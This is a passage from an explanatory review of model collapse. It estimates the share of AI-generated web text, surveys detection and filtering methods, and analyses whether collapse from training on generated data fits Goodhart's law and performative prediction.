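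This result arose largely because some of the extra pictures came from a model that reflected the opposite preferences. The caption example is more worrying because the choices are sound and the harm comes from how the models pass on the side effects of those choices. Developers could avoid the first problem by recording whose preferences a dataset reflects, but they would have trouble seeing the second in any single round.

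### Preferences that follow the models

People's tastes can also change with what they see. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let preferences move towards the average output of the latest model after every round. Without human data, any output can then become the only one left, and an output with a large enough early lead will do so.

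The model alone can give one kind of picture its lead. Suppose it produces three kinds with shares of 40, 30 and 30 percent, and people start with no preference. After each round, their taste moves halfway towards what they have just seen. If they choose among many pictures as sharply as in the experiments by Wei and colleagues, the first kind stays at 40 percent in round one, then grows to 46, 61, 86 and 99 percent over the next four rounds. The shares would have stayed the same if people's preferences had been fixed. Instead, people come to prefer the kind they see most, and their choices train the next model to produce more of it.

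The experiments are weaker evidence for this than the theory. On CIFAR-10, simulated users who initially preferred aeroplanes raised the share of aeroplanes in the model's output from about 10 to over 95 percent in 20 rounds, and users who initially preferred cats shifted it towards cats. But preferences moved only 1 percent of the way towards the model's output in each round, and fixed preferences would have produced much the same outcome.

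With 90 percent human data, both groups of users ended up with nearly equal shares of all ten classes. Wei and colleagues prove that with enough human data, the loop reaches the same outcome from any starting point. At the sharpness of choice used in the experiments, however, their proof requires that no more than about one example in ten billion be generated, so it does not explain why 10 percent generated data was safe.

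The choice of human data can matter as much as the amount. Wei and colleagues simulated users who favoured aeroplanes, and wanted each of four classes, including frogs and ships, to keep at least 8 percent of the output. All four classes fell short when human photographs made up half the training data and were spread evenly across all classes. A third was enough when they chose the photographs with those four classes in mind.

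## How much generated text is on the web and what it has done so far

Estimates of the share of web pages that contained generated text by 2026 range from a tenth to about a third, mostly because researchers count different things.

### What the surveys count

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) is a study by the Pew Research Center, an American research institute. The researchers took 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They ran the pages through Open Pangram, a free detector that scores text from 0 (human) to 1 (generated), and counted those that scored at least 0.2. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10 percent of pages did. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35 percent.

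The National used the second figure in its headline, *One in three new web pages shows signs of AI generation* (2026). Only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a publication date in their code, so the figure is based on at most about 1,500 pages. Pew Research Center acknowledges in its methodology that dated pages are not a random sample of the web.

The detector flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, and most of these were probably false alarms. The Pew team also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial detector. The two detectors agreed on 96 percent of them, but mostly on pages that neither flagged. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.61. If both detectors flagged about the same number of pages, each missed more than a third of the pages the other flagged.

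In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) got a much higher figure from the same archive. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 snapshots, used two detectors, and corrected for the detectors' errors. They estimated that 24 percent of pages contained generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year in 2023 and 2024 and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

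Visokay and colleagues' estimate for English-only pages was 33 percent, more than three times Pew's 10 percent, although both teams relied mainly on Open Pangram. Correcting for missed pages explains little of this gap. If the detector finds about 73 percent of generated English text and wrongly flags 1 percent of human pages, Pew's estimate rises only to about 13 percent. The choice of pages and the cutoff probably matter more. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, and their looser cutoff flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages from before 2022.

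The margin of error, 22.9 to 24.4 percent, also looks too narrow, because the corrected estimate for December 2021 is still about 2 percent, and chatbots had written almost none of the web by then.

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled newly archived English pages from the Internet Archive and ran them through an earlier version of Pangram's commercial detector. The share classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted had reached about 35 percent by mid-2025. When Visokay and colleagues tested the detector's successor, it wrongly flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022.

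*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole sites, using 15 pages from each, and counted a site as machine-written only if models had written most of its text. This method wrongly flags only 0.12 percent of human-written sites, because errors on single pages tend to cancel out. Of the 2,839 sites that first appeared in the sample in early 2026, 21 percent were mostly machine-written.

| Study | What it counts | Period | Share |
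|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages only in English | August 2026 | 33% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages | Early 2025 | 35% |
| He and Govindan | New sites with mostly generated text | Early 2026 | 21% |

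The marketing firm Graphite has suggested that AI now writes as many online articles as people do, according to The National. Visokay and colleagues report that the AI-written share in Graphite's data stayed roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026. Generated text could still be growing rapidly as a share of the whole web, because that share rises as long as new pages contain a higher proportion of it than old ones.

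Generated text is much less common in some places. An audit of 1,500 American newspapers, which Visokay and colleagues also cite, found AI use in about 9 percent of articles in summer 2025. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which used a deliberately cautious detector, reports that generated text peaked at between 1 and 8 percent of comments in individual Reddit communities during 2023.

### Edited and translated text

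Detectors look for patterns in wording, so they may flag text whose ideas are entirely the writer's own if a chatbot corrected the English. Visokay and colleagues tested their two detectors on essays and scientific texts that people had written together with a model. One detector flagged 94 percent of them and the other 34 percent. Which result is better depends on whether edited text should count as generated. A light edit matters less for model collapse than a page written entirely by a model, because the author's unusual facts can survive the edit even if the unusual phrasing is lost.

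Machine translation has the same ambiguity, because it combines a person's content with a model's wording. He and Govindan note that machine translation accounts for much of the web in languages with few speakers online. Detectors are also hardest to check in these languages. Open Pangram detected only 36 percent of generated texts in a non-English benchmark. More than half of the non-English pages in Visokay and colleagues' sample were in languages that none of their test sets covered.

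Pages that mix English with another language caused the opposite problem. The detector flagged 28.5 percent of such pages from before 2022, apparently because of site templates. If 20 percent of these pages now contain generated text, as Visokay and colleagues estimate, and the detector finds 73 percent of those, about six in ten of its flags on bilingual pages are false. Researchers can subtract such errors from a total, but a developer who deletes the flagged bilingual pages would mostly delete pages written by people.

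### Why a share of pages is not a share of training data

Developers usually combine snapshots from many years. Based on the growth rates that Visokay and colleagues report, generated pages would make up about 6 percent of a dataset drawn equally from every snapshot since January 2019, compared with 24 percent of the latest snapshot alone. New snapshots also contain a lot of old text. According to *Dated Data* (2024), a Common Crawl snapshot from 2023 contains many old versions of Wikipedia articles, some from as far back as 2016.

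Developers discard most of the pages they collect. *FineWeb*, from the company Hugging Face, describes an open training set of 15 trillion tokens built from Common Crawl, and an educational version that keeps only the 8 percent a classifier rated most highly. A filter like this could lower the generated share by removing junk, or raise it, since chatbots write tidy explanatory prose. Developers also repeat some sources and add generated text on purpose, neither of which shows up in a survey of web pages.

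### Changes in the language of the web

Generated text has made the web somewhat more uniform in meaning. Dolezal and colleagues compared numerical representations of the pages' content and found an average similarity of 0.070 between pairs of AI pages and 0.053 between pairs of other pages, on a scale where 1 means identical. Both figures are low because random web pages have little in common, but the figure for AI pages is a third higher. Average similarity was also higher in months with more generated text.

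They found no significant link between the amount of generated text and factual errors or uniformity of style. However, they had only 33 monthly samples, so a correlation had to exceed about 0.34 to count as significant, and they could easily have missed a moderate effect. The correlation for style was 0.24, in the direction that most people in their survey expected. The rise in similarity could also have other causes, because anything that grew steadily between 2022 and 2025 would correlate with generated text.

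Bestvater and colleagues counted writing habits typical of chatbots on pages published after ChatGPT's release. The table shows how often each habit appeared per 10,000 words, averaged over the first half of each year.

| Feature | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 11.2 |
| Oxford commas | 34.0 | 46.3 | 48.4 | 55.5 |
| Words such as "delve" and "tapestry" | 11.9 | 25.7 | 24.8 | 26.0 |
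| Phrases like "it's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

Generated pages could account for these increases even if people had not changed how they write. If people wrote 65 percent of the pages and still used 5.8 em dashes per 10,000 words, the other 35 percent would need about 21 per 10,000 words to produce the 2026 average. That is less than four times the human rate, which is plausible for a chatbot.

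The frequency of words that language models overuse more than doubled by early 2024, then stayed level while generated text kept spreading. Newer models may use these words less, or the first figure may be unreliable because few pages in early 2023 carried a date after ChatGPT's release. Either way, a word list compiled for one set of models is a poor measure of how much generated text there is.

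It is harder to establish whether people now write more like models. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) reports that English news text kept the same variety of words and grammar over time, which is evidence against a broad loss of variety in professional prose. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, cite experiments in which people who wrote or brainstormed with a chatbot produced less varied content. Those experiments cover only what people produce while using the tool, so researchers would need speech or writing produced without a chatbot to show a lasting change of habit.

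A detector cannot settle whether a writer pasted in a chatbot's output or picked up its style, because it analyzes only the text, which would be much the same in both cases. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI, and Visokay and colleagues report that nobody has reached a firm conclusion.

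### Whether deployed models have got worse

Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale, was still rising in November 2026. That is hard to reconcile with a general rise in error among the best models. But these models also had more computing power and better training methods, which could hide some harm caused by the training data. Benchmarks also seldom cover rare cases, the tails of the distribution. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) argues that collapse in language is likely to be subtle and hard to detect, with rare forms gradually disappearing.

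In 2024, Hugging Face compared models that differed mainly in the age of their web data. It trained two models with 1.8 billion parameters on each of 96 Common Crawl snapshots, using 27 billion tokens each time, and measured their benchmark scores. It also counted phrases such as "delve" and "as a large language model" as a rough sign of generated text. These phrases became much more common in snapshots after early 2023, yet models trained on the latest snapshots did especially well on the benchmarks.

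This is good evidence against immediate harm, but it covers only a period when generated text was a small share of the web. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 7 percent of .com pages contained generated text in early 2024, compared with nearly 30 percent in August 2026. Hugging Face also could not explain why scores varied between snapshots, and it warned that much larger training runs might give a different result.

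Comparisons across releases show models becoming more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) compares models that competing companies released over three years. On a task of listing original uses for everyday objects, the average distance in meaning between different companies' answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. The decline appeared in all 1,000 random selections of models, so it does not depend on a few unusual ones.

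Other studies find that individual models give a narrow range of answers. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) found that leading models often give a few standard answers when many are valid. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) found that models made less varied factual claims than a web search returned, and that larger models' claims were less varied than those of smaller models.

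These patterns resemble lost tails, but most of the narrowing seems to happen after a model has learned from the web. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compares the base versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 with their instruction-tuned versions, which learned from the same web data. When asked for a story beginning "Once upon a time", the tuned versions wrote far less varied stories. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* also found less variety in newer models, but it compared old base models with new tuned ones, so it can't separate the effect of tuning from that of age.

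Karouzos and colleagues traced the loss of diversity step by step in Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish every stage of training. They asked for 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

| Version | Learning from example answers | Learning from preferences | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
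|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

The biggest loss of diversity came when the Think version was trained on 2.3 million reasoning examples, all written by two other models. The Instruct version started from that narrowed model but recovered some diversity after training on new examples from more sources. RL-Zero skipped the examples and kept almost all of its diversity. Generated data may therefore already be narrowing deployed models, but through examples that developers choose rather than web pages collected unintentionally. The comparison cannot show whether equally uniform human examples would have had the same effect.

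Some of the lost variety was also worthless. Removing wrong answers accounted for 62 percent of the decline in diversity on a set of short programming problems, but only about 17 percent on a test of following instructions. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) cites evidence that a model can lose variety overall without losing it among its good answers.

### How developers can protect human text

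The safest protection against generated text is to use sources from before 2022. Web snapshots and printed books from that time contain almost none, and some developers buy and scan the books. But the supply of this older text is fixed, and its facts go out of date. *Dated Data* found that a model trained on the open RedPajama collection best matched Wikipedia as it stood in mid-2019, even though the collection included a much newer copy. More than 80 percent of the collection's Wikipedia documents were older versions. Relying more heavily on archives would make a model's knowledge even more dated.

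For newer text, developers could look for provenance marks. One kind is a watermark, a faint statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that software can later recognise. Watermarks can't be used to identify output from models that don't add them. Dolezal and colleagues also call text watermarks easy to circumvent and doubt that laws requiring them will be enough. They suggest certifying human work instead, with cryptographic signatures that record where a text came from. A signature can show who published a text and whether it has been changed since, but a person can still sign something that a chatbot wrote.

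Detectors work on unmarked text, but free ones increasingly miss text from newer models. In mid-2025, He and Govindan built their method on Binoculars, a free detector. When they tested it in September 2026 on 67 sites from a commercial AI website builder, it missed every one. It also missed all the sites they had made with GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and three other recent models, so their 21 percent figure is a lower bound.

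In a follow-up test, Pangram's commercial detector correctly classified all 1,320 pages, half of which were generated. But it costs about 7 cents a page. At that price, checking the 1.6 billion usable pages in a typical Common Crawl snapshot would cost over $100 million. Checking them with the free detector would cost about $300,000. A large developer could presumably build its own detector, but would have to update it for each new family of models.

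A simpler way to avoid generated text is to favour well-connected sites. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many important sites link to them. In August 2026, generated text appeared on 12 percent of pages on the best-connected sites and 27 percent on the least connected. On .edu and .gov sites, it was about 6 percent. But the two least connected groups of sites hold 70 percent of all pages, including those of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and an Elks Lodge in Florida. Dropping those groups would remove much of the web's variety as well as much generated text.

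*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whole collections of text instead of single pages. Its score combines vocabulary range, the frequency of rare phrases, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable a text is. The score measures how much a collection differs from human text written before chatbots, and developers can use it to remove the most suspicious parts. It ranked collections well by how much generated text they contained, even when that text came from a model family that was not used to develop it.

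Legal documents, medical notes and computer code are naturally repetitive, so such a test can mistake them for generated text. With a simple threshold, the false alarm rate was four times the intended rate, and Myakala and colleagues needed a more careful calibration to lower it. They also found that developers risk doing harm if they remove more text than models wrote. Generated text had not lowered accuracy in their small experiments, so they could not test whether removing it helps.

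## Whether model collapse is a Goodhart failure

Developers cannot directly measure how well a model has learned human language, so they use its ability to predict the text they have collected as a proxy. As generated text spreads through the collection, a good prediction score becomes weaker evidence that the model has learned human language. Model collapse therefore looks like an example of Goodhart's law, which describes proxies that stop tracking their goals because people optimize them. The classification matters in practice because optimizing less, a standard remedy for a Goodhart failure, cannot bring back a rare word that the latest sample missed by chance.

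### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once someone relies on them "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimization destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four kinds:

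- Regressional: selecting for a proxy also selects for its errors. A basketball team that drafts players by height alone, an example in *Embedded Agency* (2019), gets tall players but not the best ones.
- Extremal: optimization pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. The rule that links wind speed to height near the ground fails in the upper atmosphere.
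- Causal: the optimizer's own actions change the relationship. Someone who builds many windmills where the wind is strong can slow the wind there.
- Adversarial: other people with different aims exploit the proxy. According to a well-known story, people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a government reward for dead ones.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest of these. Suppose a proxy equals the goal plus an independent error, and the goal and the error follow bell curves of the same width. Candidates who score 2 points above average on the proxy are then, on average, 1 point above average on the goal. Selecting on the proxy still helps, but it improves the goal by only half as much as the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this shortfall unavoidable with any inexact measure.

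Regressional and extremal Goodhart failures require only selecting among existing options. Causal Goodhart failures require an intervention that changes the world, and they can happen even to someone who perfectly understood the original relationship between the proxy and the goal.

### Models that change their own data

A bank may charge higher interest to applicants it considers likely to default, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative because they influence the outcomes they predict.

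Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data after a model with parameters θ is deployed. "The best model" can then mean two things. A *stable* model is the one that best fits the data its own deployment produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. An *optimal* model has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data it produces.

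One example is a coin that responds to forecasts. It lands heads with a probability of 70 percent plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 percent. The stable forecast is 75 percent, because the coin then lands heads 75 percent of the time. The forecast with the lowest average squared error, however, is 83 percent. The coin then lands heads only 77 percent of the time, so the forecast is off by more than 6 points. But the higher forecast also makes the coin more predictable, and the average squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183.

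*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) compares stable models to echo chambers because new data give the developer no reason to change the model, although a better one may exist.

Bertrand and colleagues relate their work on generative models to this framework. In both cases, a model's output changes the data for later training, and researchers look for models that retraining leaves unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues prove convergence for strongly convex losses, which curve upward everywhere and have a single minimum. Neural network losses do not have this shape, so Bertrand and colleagues assume it only near the best model and also require enough human data.

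When a model trains only on its own output, the distribution map assigns to each model the distribution of that output. With unlimited data and perfect fitting, every such model is stable, whether it is good or bad.

The model with the lowest loss on data that includes its own output is worse than the stable model, which is the one that retraining leaves unchanged. A model's average loss on its own output equals the entropy of that output, which falls to zero when the model always produces the same text. Total collapse is therefore the best possible result by this measure. Human data weaken this effect but do not remove it. Suppose people follow a phrase with "tea" 70 percent of the time and "coffee" otherwise, and the training data is half human text and half the model's own output. The stable model also gives "tea" a probability of 70 percent, while the model with the lowest loss gives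 it about 90 percent.

Retraining moves towards stable models, so it is not by itself a search for this optimum. But a company could drift towards the optimum if it compared its models by how well each predicted the web text that appeared after that model's release. A model that had made the web more monotonous would be tested on text that was easier to predict.

### How a loop amplifies bias

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* cites Taori and Hashimoto (2023) as one reason researchers worry that feedback between models and data will amplify a model's behaviour.

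Whether a bias grows depends heavily on how the model chooses its answers. Suppose human writers refer to an unnamed nurse as "she" 80 percent of the time, and half of each new training set comes from the latest model. If the model samples pronouns according to its probabilities, it also writes "she" 80 percent of the time, and the bias doesn't change. If it always picks the likelier pronoun, it writes "she" every time. The next training set then uses "she" 90 percent of the time, and the next model still writes "she" every time.

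Without any human text, the training data would reach 100 percent after one round. The rule for picking answers creates the exaggeration, which the loop then stores and spreads. Pure sampling and greedy decoding differ in the same way, but here the difference affects a social bias instead of rare words.

The distribution map accounts for this kind of change well because it describes whole distributions. Sampling loss happens later, when a developer draws a finite training set from the distribution the map provides. A model that is stable under the map can therefore still lose words when it is retrained on a finite sample.

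Accumulation also fits the performative prediction framework awkwardly, because Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same data, while the contents of a growing pool depend on every earlier model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes extensions that fit more closely, in which the data also depend on the previous state of the world.

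### Reasons to call it a Goodhart failure

Few researchers have explicitly said whether model collapse falls under Goodhart's law, and there are no established camps on the question. One exception is *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026), a paper from Alibaba that is mainly about why AI agents need predictable environments. It distinguishes two end states for models that learn from generated data. A model that imitates itself moves toward a "Shumailov attractor", while a loop with an imperfect verifier moves toward a "Goodhart attractor". On this view, ordinary model collapse is not a Goodhart failure.

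The argument for counting model collapse as a Goodhart failure is that developers' use of a proxy helped make it less reliable. Developers want a model that fits human language, and they train it to fit the current corpus. Before chatbots, people had written nearly all of that corpus, so it was a close proxy for human language. Developers then released models that fit the corpus well, people published those models' output, and the next corpus became a less reliable guide to human language.

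The table shows how far a model's average loss on its own output can differ from its average loss on human heights, for a typical run of the height model with 100 heights per generation. It leaves out the drift of the mean across generations, which would raise the losses in the last column.

| Generation | Standard deviation | Loss on own output | Loss on human heights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 10 cm | 3.72 | 3.72 |
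| About 140 | 5 cm | 3.03 | 4.53 |
| About 320 | 2 cm | 2.11 | 14.1 |

A developer who tested the model only on current data would see steady improvement, because nearly identical heights are easy to predict. But the model would be getting much worse at its real task. Goodhart failures usually look like this from outside, with the proxy improving as performance on the goal declines.

### Reasons to keep it separate

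The same table can also support the opposite view, because nobody in that loop is trying to make heights more alike. Each model reproduces its training data as faithfully as it can, and the heights become more alike through random sampling. Xu and colleagues describe the process as a random walk of the model's parameters, which has no target, whereas optimization would push every run in the same direction.

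The same mathematics describes model collapse and genetic drift, which removes rare gene variants from a population. Genetic drift involves no goal, no proxy and nobody optimizing anything, so the mathematics alone doesn't make model collapse a Goodhart failure.

A second argument comes from Hardt's ideal loop without fresh human data. The developer relies entirely on text the model wrote, yet the model never changes, so self-training alone does not cause the damage.

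The third argument is that sampling loss slows as samples get larger, whereas the harm from a Goodhart failure grows with the effort put into optimizing the proxy.

The best-known measurements of such harm come from chatbot training, where developers train a chatbot to score highly on a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues used one large reward model in place of human judgement and trained other reward models on its ratings. They then optimized language models to score highly on these other reward models. Those scores kept rising, while the scores from the large reward model rose at first and then fell.

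Pure sampling has no such phase of reliable improvement.

The argument about larger samples is weaker than it appears, because more data can also reduce a Goodhart failure. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on more data were harder to exploit. Sample size affects the quality of the proxy, not how hard developers optimize against it. A fairer test would keep the data fixed and measure what happens when developers optimize harder.

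When a corpus contains some generated text, optimizing the proxy harder can reduce the harm, because a model that fits human language more closely generates text that damages the next corpus less. In the earlier example of estimating an average, halving the error of the generated data cuts the loss floor to a quarter. Harder optimization stops helping if the model starts to overfit its training set.

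### Whether overfitting counts

That last exception is overfitting, in which a model matches its training data so closely that it gets worse on new data. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, say that overfitting "can be regarded as an instance of Goodhart's law". They treat a model's expected performance on all data from the source as the goal, and its performance on a finite training set as the proxy. Under this definition, much more of model collapse counts as a Goodhart failure.

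The ten-word example shows why. After one round, the sample held four copies of "apple", four of "pear", two of "fig" and none of "quince". The model that fits this sample best gives "quince" a probability of zero. A more cautious method, called smoothing, might add one imaginary copy of each word before computing the probabilities, which gives "quince" a probability of 1 in 14.

| Model | Average loss on the sample | Average loss on human words |
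|---|---|---|
| Best fit | 1.05 | Infinite |
| With smoothing | 1.13 | 1.24 |

The best fit scores best on the proxy but fails completely on the goal, because it has lost the word "quince", which human writers still use. In this case, optimizing less would have kept the word. This is a Goodhart failure by El-Mhamdi and Hoang's definition, even though every draw was unbiased.

The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* supports a narrower definition that excludes regressional Goodhart. If taller players are better on average across the whole range of heights, a coach who selects for height will miss the best player because of an error that was always in the measure. Height remains as good a measure as before. The post suggests reserving the term "Goodhart" for failures beyond this unavoidable error.

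A finite sample is an imperfect measure in much the same way, because it contains random errors before anyone fits a model to it. Those errors do not count as Goodhart failures under the narrow definition. A developer who fits them too closely adds a further, avoidable error, which would be a stronger candidate.

The limits of smoothing show how much of the loss is unrelated to overfitting. Smoothing could protect "quince" only because the developer already knew the word and put it on the list. The sample doesn't contain the word, so no learning method could have recovered it from the sample alone. *Embedded Agency* suggests Bayesian statistics as the remedy for regressional Goodhart, which means combining the data with prior knowledge, so in this loop the remedy works only as well as that knowledge does.

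Smoothing can also do harm when every generation repeats it. With ten words per round, it moves each word's expected share towards 25 percent, so "quince" would eventually make up far more of the output than the 10 percent that people give it. The regularized models of Jangjoo and colleagues similarly end up fluctuating around preset values.

Pure sampling involves two kinds of loss. One comes from trusting a small sample too much, and it counts as a Goodhart failure if overfitting does. The other is the loss of information that the sample never contained. Even a perfectly cautious learner would lose that information, so Goodhart's law describes this loss poorly under either definition.

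### Curated loops come closest

When people choose which outputs to keep for training, the training loop gains an optimization target. Ferbach and colleagues showed that repeating this selection can produce the same model as training against a reward with an ever weaker penalty for departing from the original model. If users' choices reflect only part of what matters, the target is a proxy, and each generation optimizes it further.

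Selection pressure compounds over successive rounds. Suppose users always keep the output with the highest proxy score out of four, and the next model learns the distribution of these winners perfectly. A typical output of the second model then scores as well on the proxy as the best of four from the first. Choosing the best of four again is equivalent to choosing the best of 16 from the first model. After five rounds, it is equivalent to choosing the best of 1,024, even though users never compared more than four outputs at a time.

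How much harm this does depends on the errors in the proxy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang model the proxy as the goal plus an error and ask whether proxy and goal still agree among the highest-scoring options. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, the agreement fades, but extremely slowly. If the error follows a power law, very large errors are common enough that the highest scores come mainly from error, and further selection can worsen performance on the goal.

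They call Goodhart's law *weak* when further optimization is useless and *strong* when it is harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds a *benign* case, in which the goal varies more at the extremes than the error does and optimization remains useful.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough safety limit for errors that follow a power law. If the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, keeping fewer than the top 14 percent of options can be counterproductive. Keeping only the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. By this standard, a correlation of 0.99 is high enough for one round of choosing the best of four, which keeps roughly the top quarter, but not for two rounds, which keep roughly the top sixteenth.

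The results of Gao and colleagues suggest what would follow. For a model whose output is the best of many samples, they found that the gain in true quality follows

gain = d · (a − b·d)

where a and b are constants, and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized and the original model. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Because ideal curation is equivalent to choosing the best of ever more samples, the formula can be applied to the loop. If true quality peaked after five rounds of choosing the best of four, it would be back at its starting level after about 18. This is an extrapolation from single models to a loop, and real users choose less consistently, so the decline would probably take longer.

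The mechanism is partly extremal. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that strong optimization pushes a model towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features can dominate the score. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example of a causal failure. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and optimization then produces long answers that are no more informative. A curated loop could pass on this bias towards length, since each new model would learn from the longest answers of the last one.

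Some curated loops still do more good than harm. When the selection rule tests exactly whether a mathematical answer is right, the proxy and the goal are almost the same, so optimizing the proxy mostly advances the goal. Variety can still disappear, as it did among Ferbach and colleagues' images. Whether that is a Goodhart failure depends on the goal. A user who wants only the most attractive picture gets it, but a developer who also wants to represent all human pictures has optimized an incomplete proxy.

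### The four kinds in three loops

The table applies the four kinds to three versions of the loop. In pure sampling, each model learns only from unbiased, unfiltered output. A contaminated corpus mixes human text with unmarked generated text. In a curated loop, people or filters choose the outputs that train the next model.

| Kind | Pure sampling | Contaminated corpus | Curated outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
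| Regressional | Only if overfitting counts | Only if overfitting counts | Yes |
| Extremal | No | Possible, through quality filters | Yes, after enough rounds |
| Causal | Present, but harmless without other errors | Yes, in a broad sense | Yes, if tastes follow the models |
| Adversarial | No | Only if someone exploits the corpus | Only if someone manipulates the choices |

Pure sampling is the weakest case for calling model collapse a Goodhart failure. The developer does intervene by having the model write the whole corpus, but the ideal loop shows that this intervention alone changes nothing.

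For a contaminated corpus, the causal kind fits best. Manheim and Garrabrant include a form called metric manipulation, in which someone changes the measure without changing the goal. Their example is a teacher who alters grades, which does nothing for the pupils' learning. Generated pages likewise change a corpus without changing how people use language. (If people start to write like chatbots, the goal moves as well, and the corpus could remain an accurate record of a less varied language.)

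The teacher alters grades on purpose, though, while a company releases a chatbot to serve customers. Manheim and Garrabrant allow for this difference, because they also attribute causal effects to a lack of foresight. The builders in their windmill example do not intend to slow the wind. The causal reading has a harder problem, because contamination depends on how much output people publish. A model that scored badly on the corpus but produced just as much text would pollute the corpus at least as much. The proxy fails because people use the model, and optimization matters mainly because good scores attract more users.

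Quality filters add an extremal failure. Suppose a classifier trained on older web pages gives tidy, explanatory prose a high score because knowledgeable authors usually wrote it. Chatbots can write such prose about anything, even when they are wrong, so a high score may not indicate a knowledgeable author on newer pages. The more strictly a developer filters by this score, the more of this chatbot prose could end up in the training set.

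Adversarial Goodhart requires someone with a conflicting aim, such as an attacker who selects bad outputs to spoil a curated dataset. Most people who publish generated text have no interest in the next model. *The Economics of Model Collapse* (2026) treats the harm they cause as an externality, meaning that it falls on others, like pollution from a factory. Each publisher gets the full benefit of cheap text but bears almost none of the damage to future training data.

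An externality is a competing explanation to Goodhart's law for the contaminated corpus, because it doesn't require anyone to mistake a proxy for a goal. Every developer could fully understand the contamination and still have too little reason to stop adding to it. This explanation also suggests a different remedy, a subsidy for labeling where data come from, which a better training score could not replace.

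### Whether performativity needs a fifth kind

The loop fits the causal kind of Goodhart failure only loosely, so one could add a fifth kind for models that spoil their own data. But Kehrenberg and colleagues write that performative prediction is more than a new name for Goodhart's law, because the environment can change without anyone deliberately manipulating a measure. If a navigation system sends thousands of drivers down the fastest road, that road becomes slow, even though no driver was trying to influence the forecast.

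This shows that performativity covers more than gaming, but so does causal Goodhart. The drivers resemble the windmills because in both cases acting on a measurement changes the thing measured. Perdomo and colleagues make the connection almost explicit when they note that their distribution map can be read as the result of a causal intervention that sets the model's parameters. A performative effect that breaks a proxy therefore already fits within the four kinds of Goodhart failure.

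Some performative effects do not make the proxy unreliable. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt considers a video platform where watch time depends partly on a video's quality and partly on the watch time the platform predicts, because the platform promotes videos it expects to do well. Suppose quality determines 10 percent of the watch time and the prediction 90 percent. Video A has a quality of 4 minutes, but the first model predicts 10. Video B has a quality of 8 minutes, but the model predicts 2.

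After one round of retraining, the predictions are 9.4 minutes for A and 2.6 for B, so the worse video still ranks far ahead. Each round removes a tenth of the remaining error in each prediction. By the eleventh round, B has overtaken A, and the predictions eventually settle at 4 for A and 8 for B. The platform optimized a measure that it was strongly influencing, and the ranking still became correct. If the predictions have even more influence, they can grow without limit, but Hardt proves that rescaling them after each round can preserve the correct ranking.

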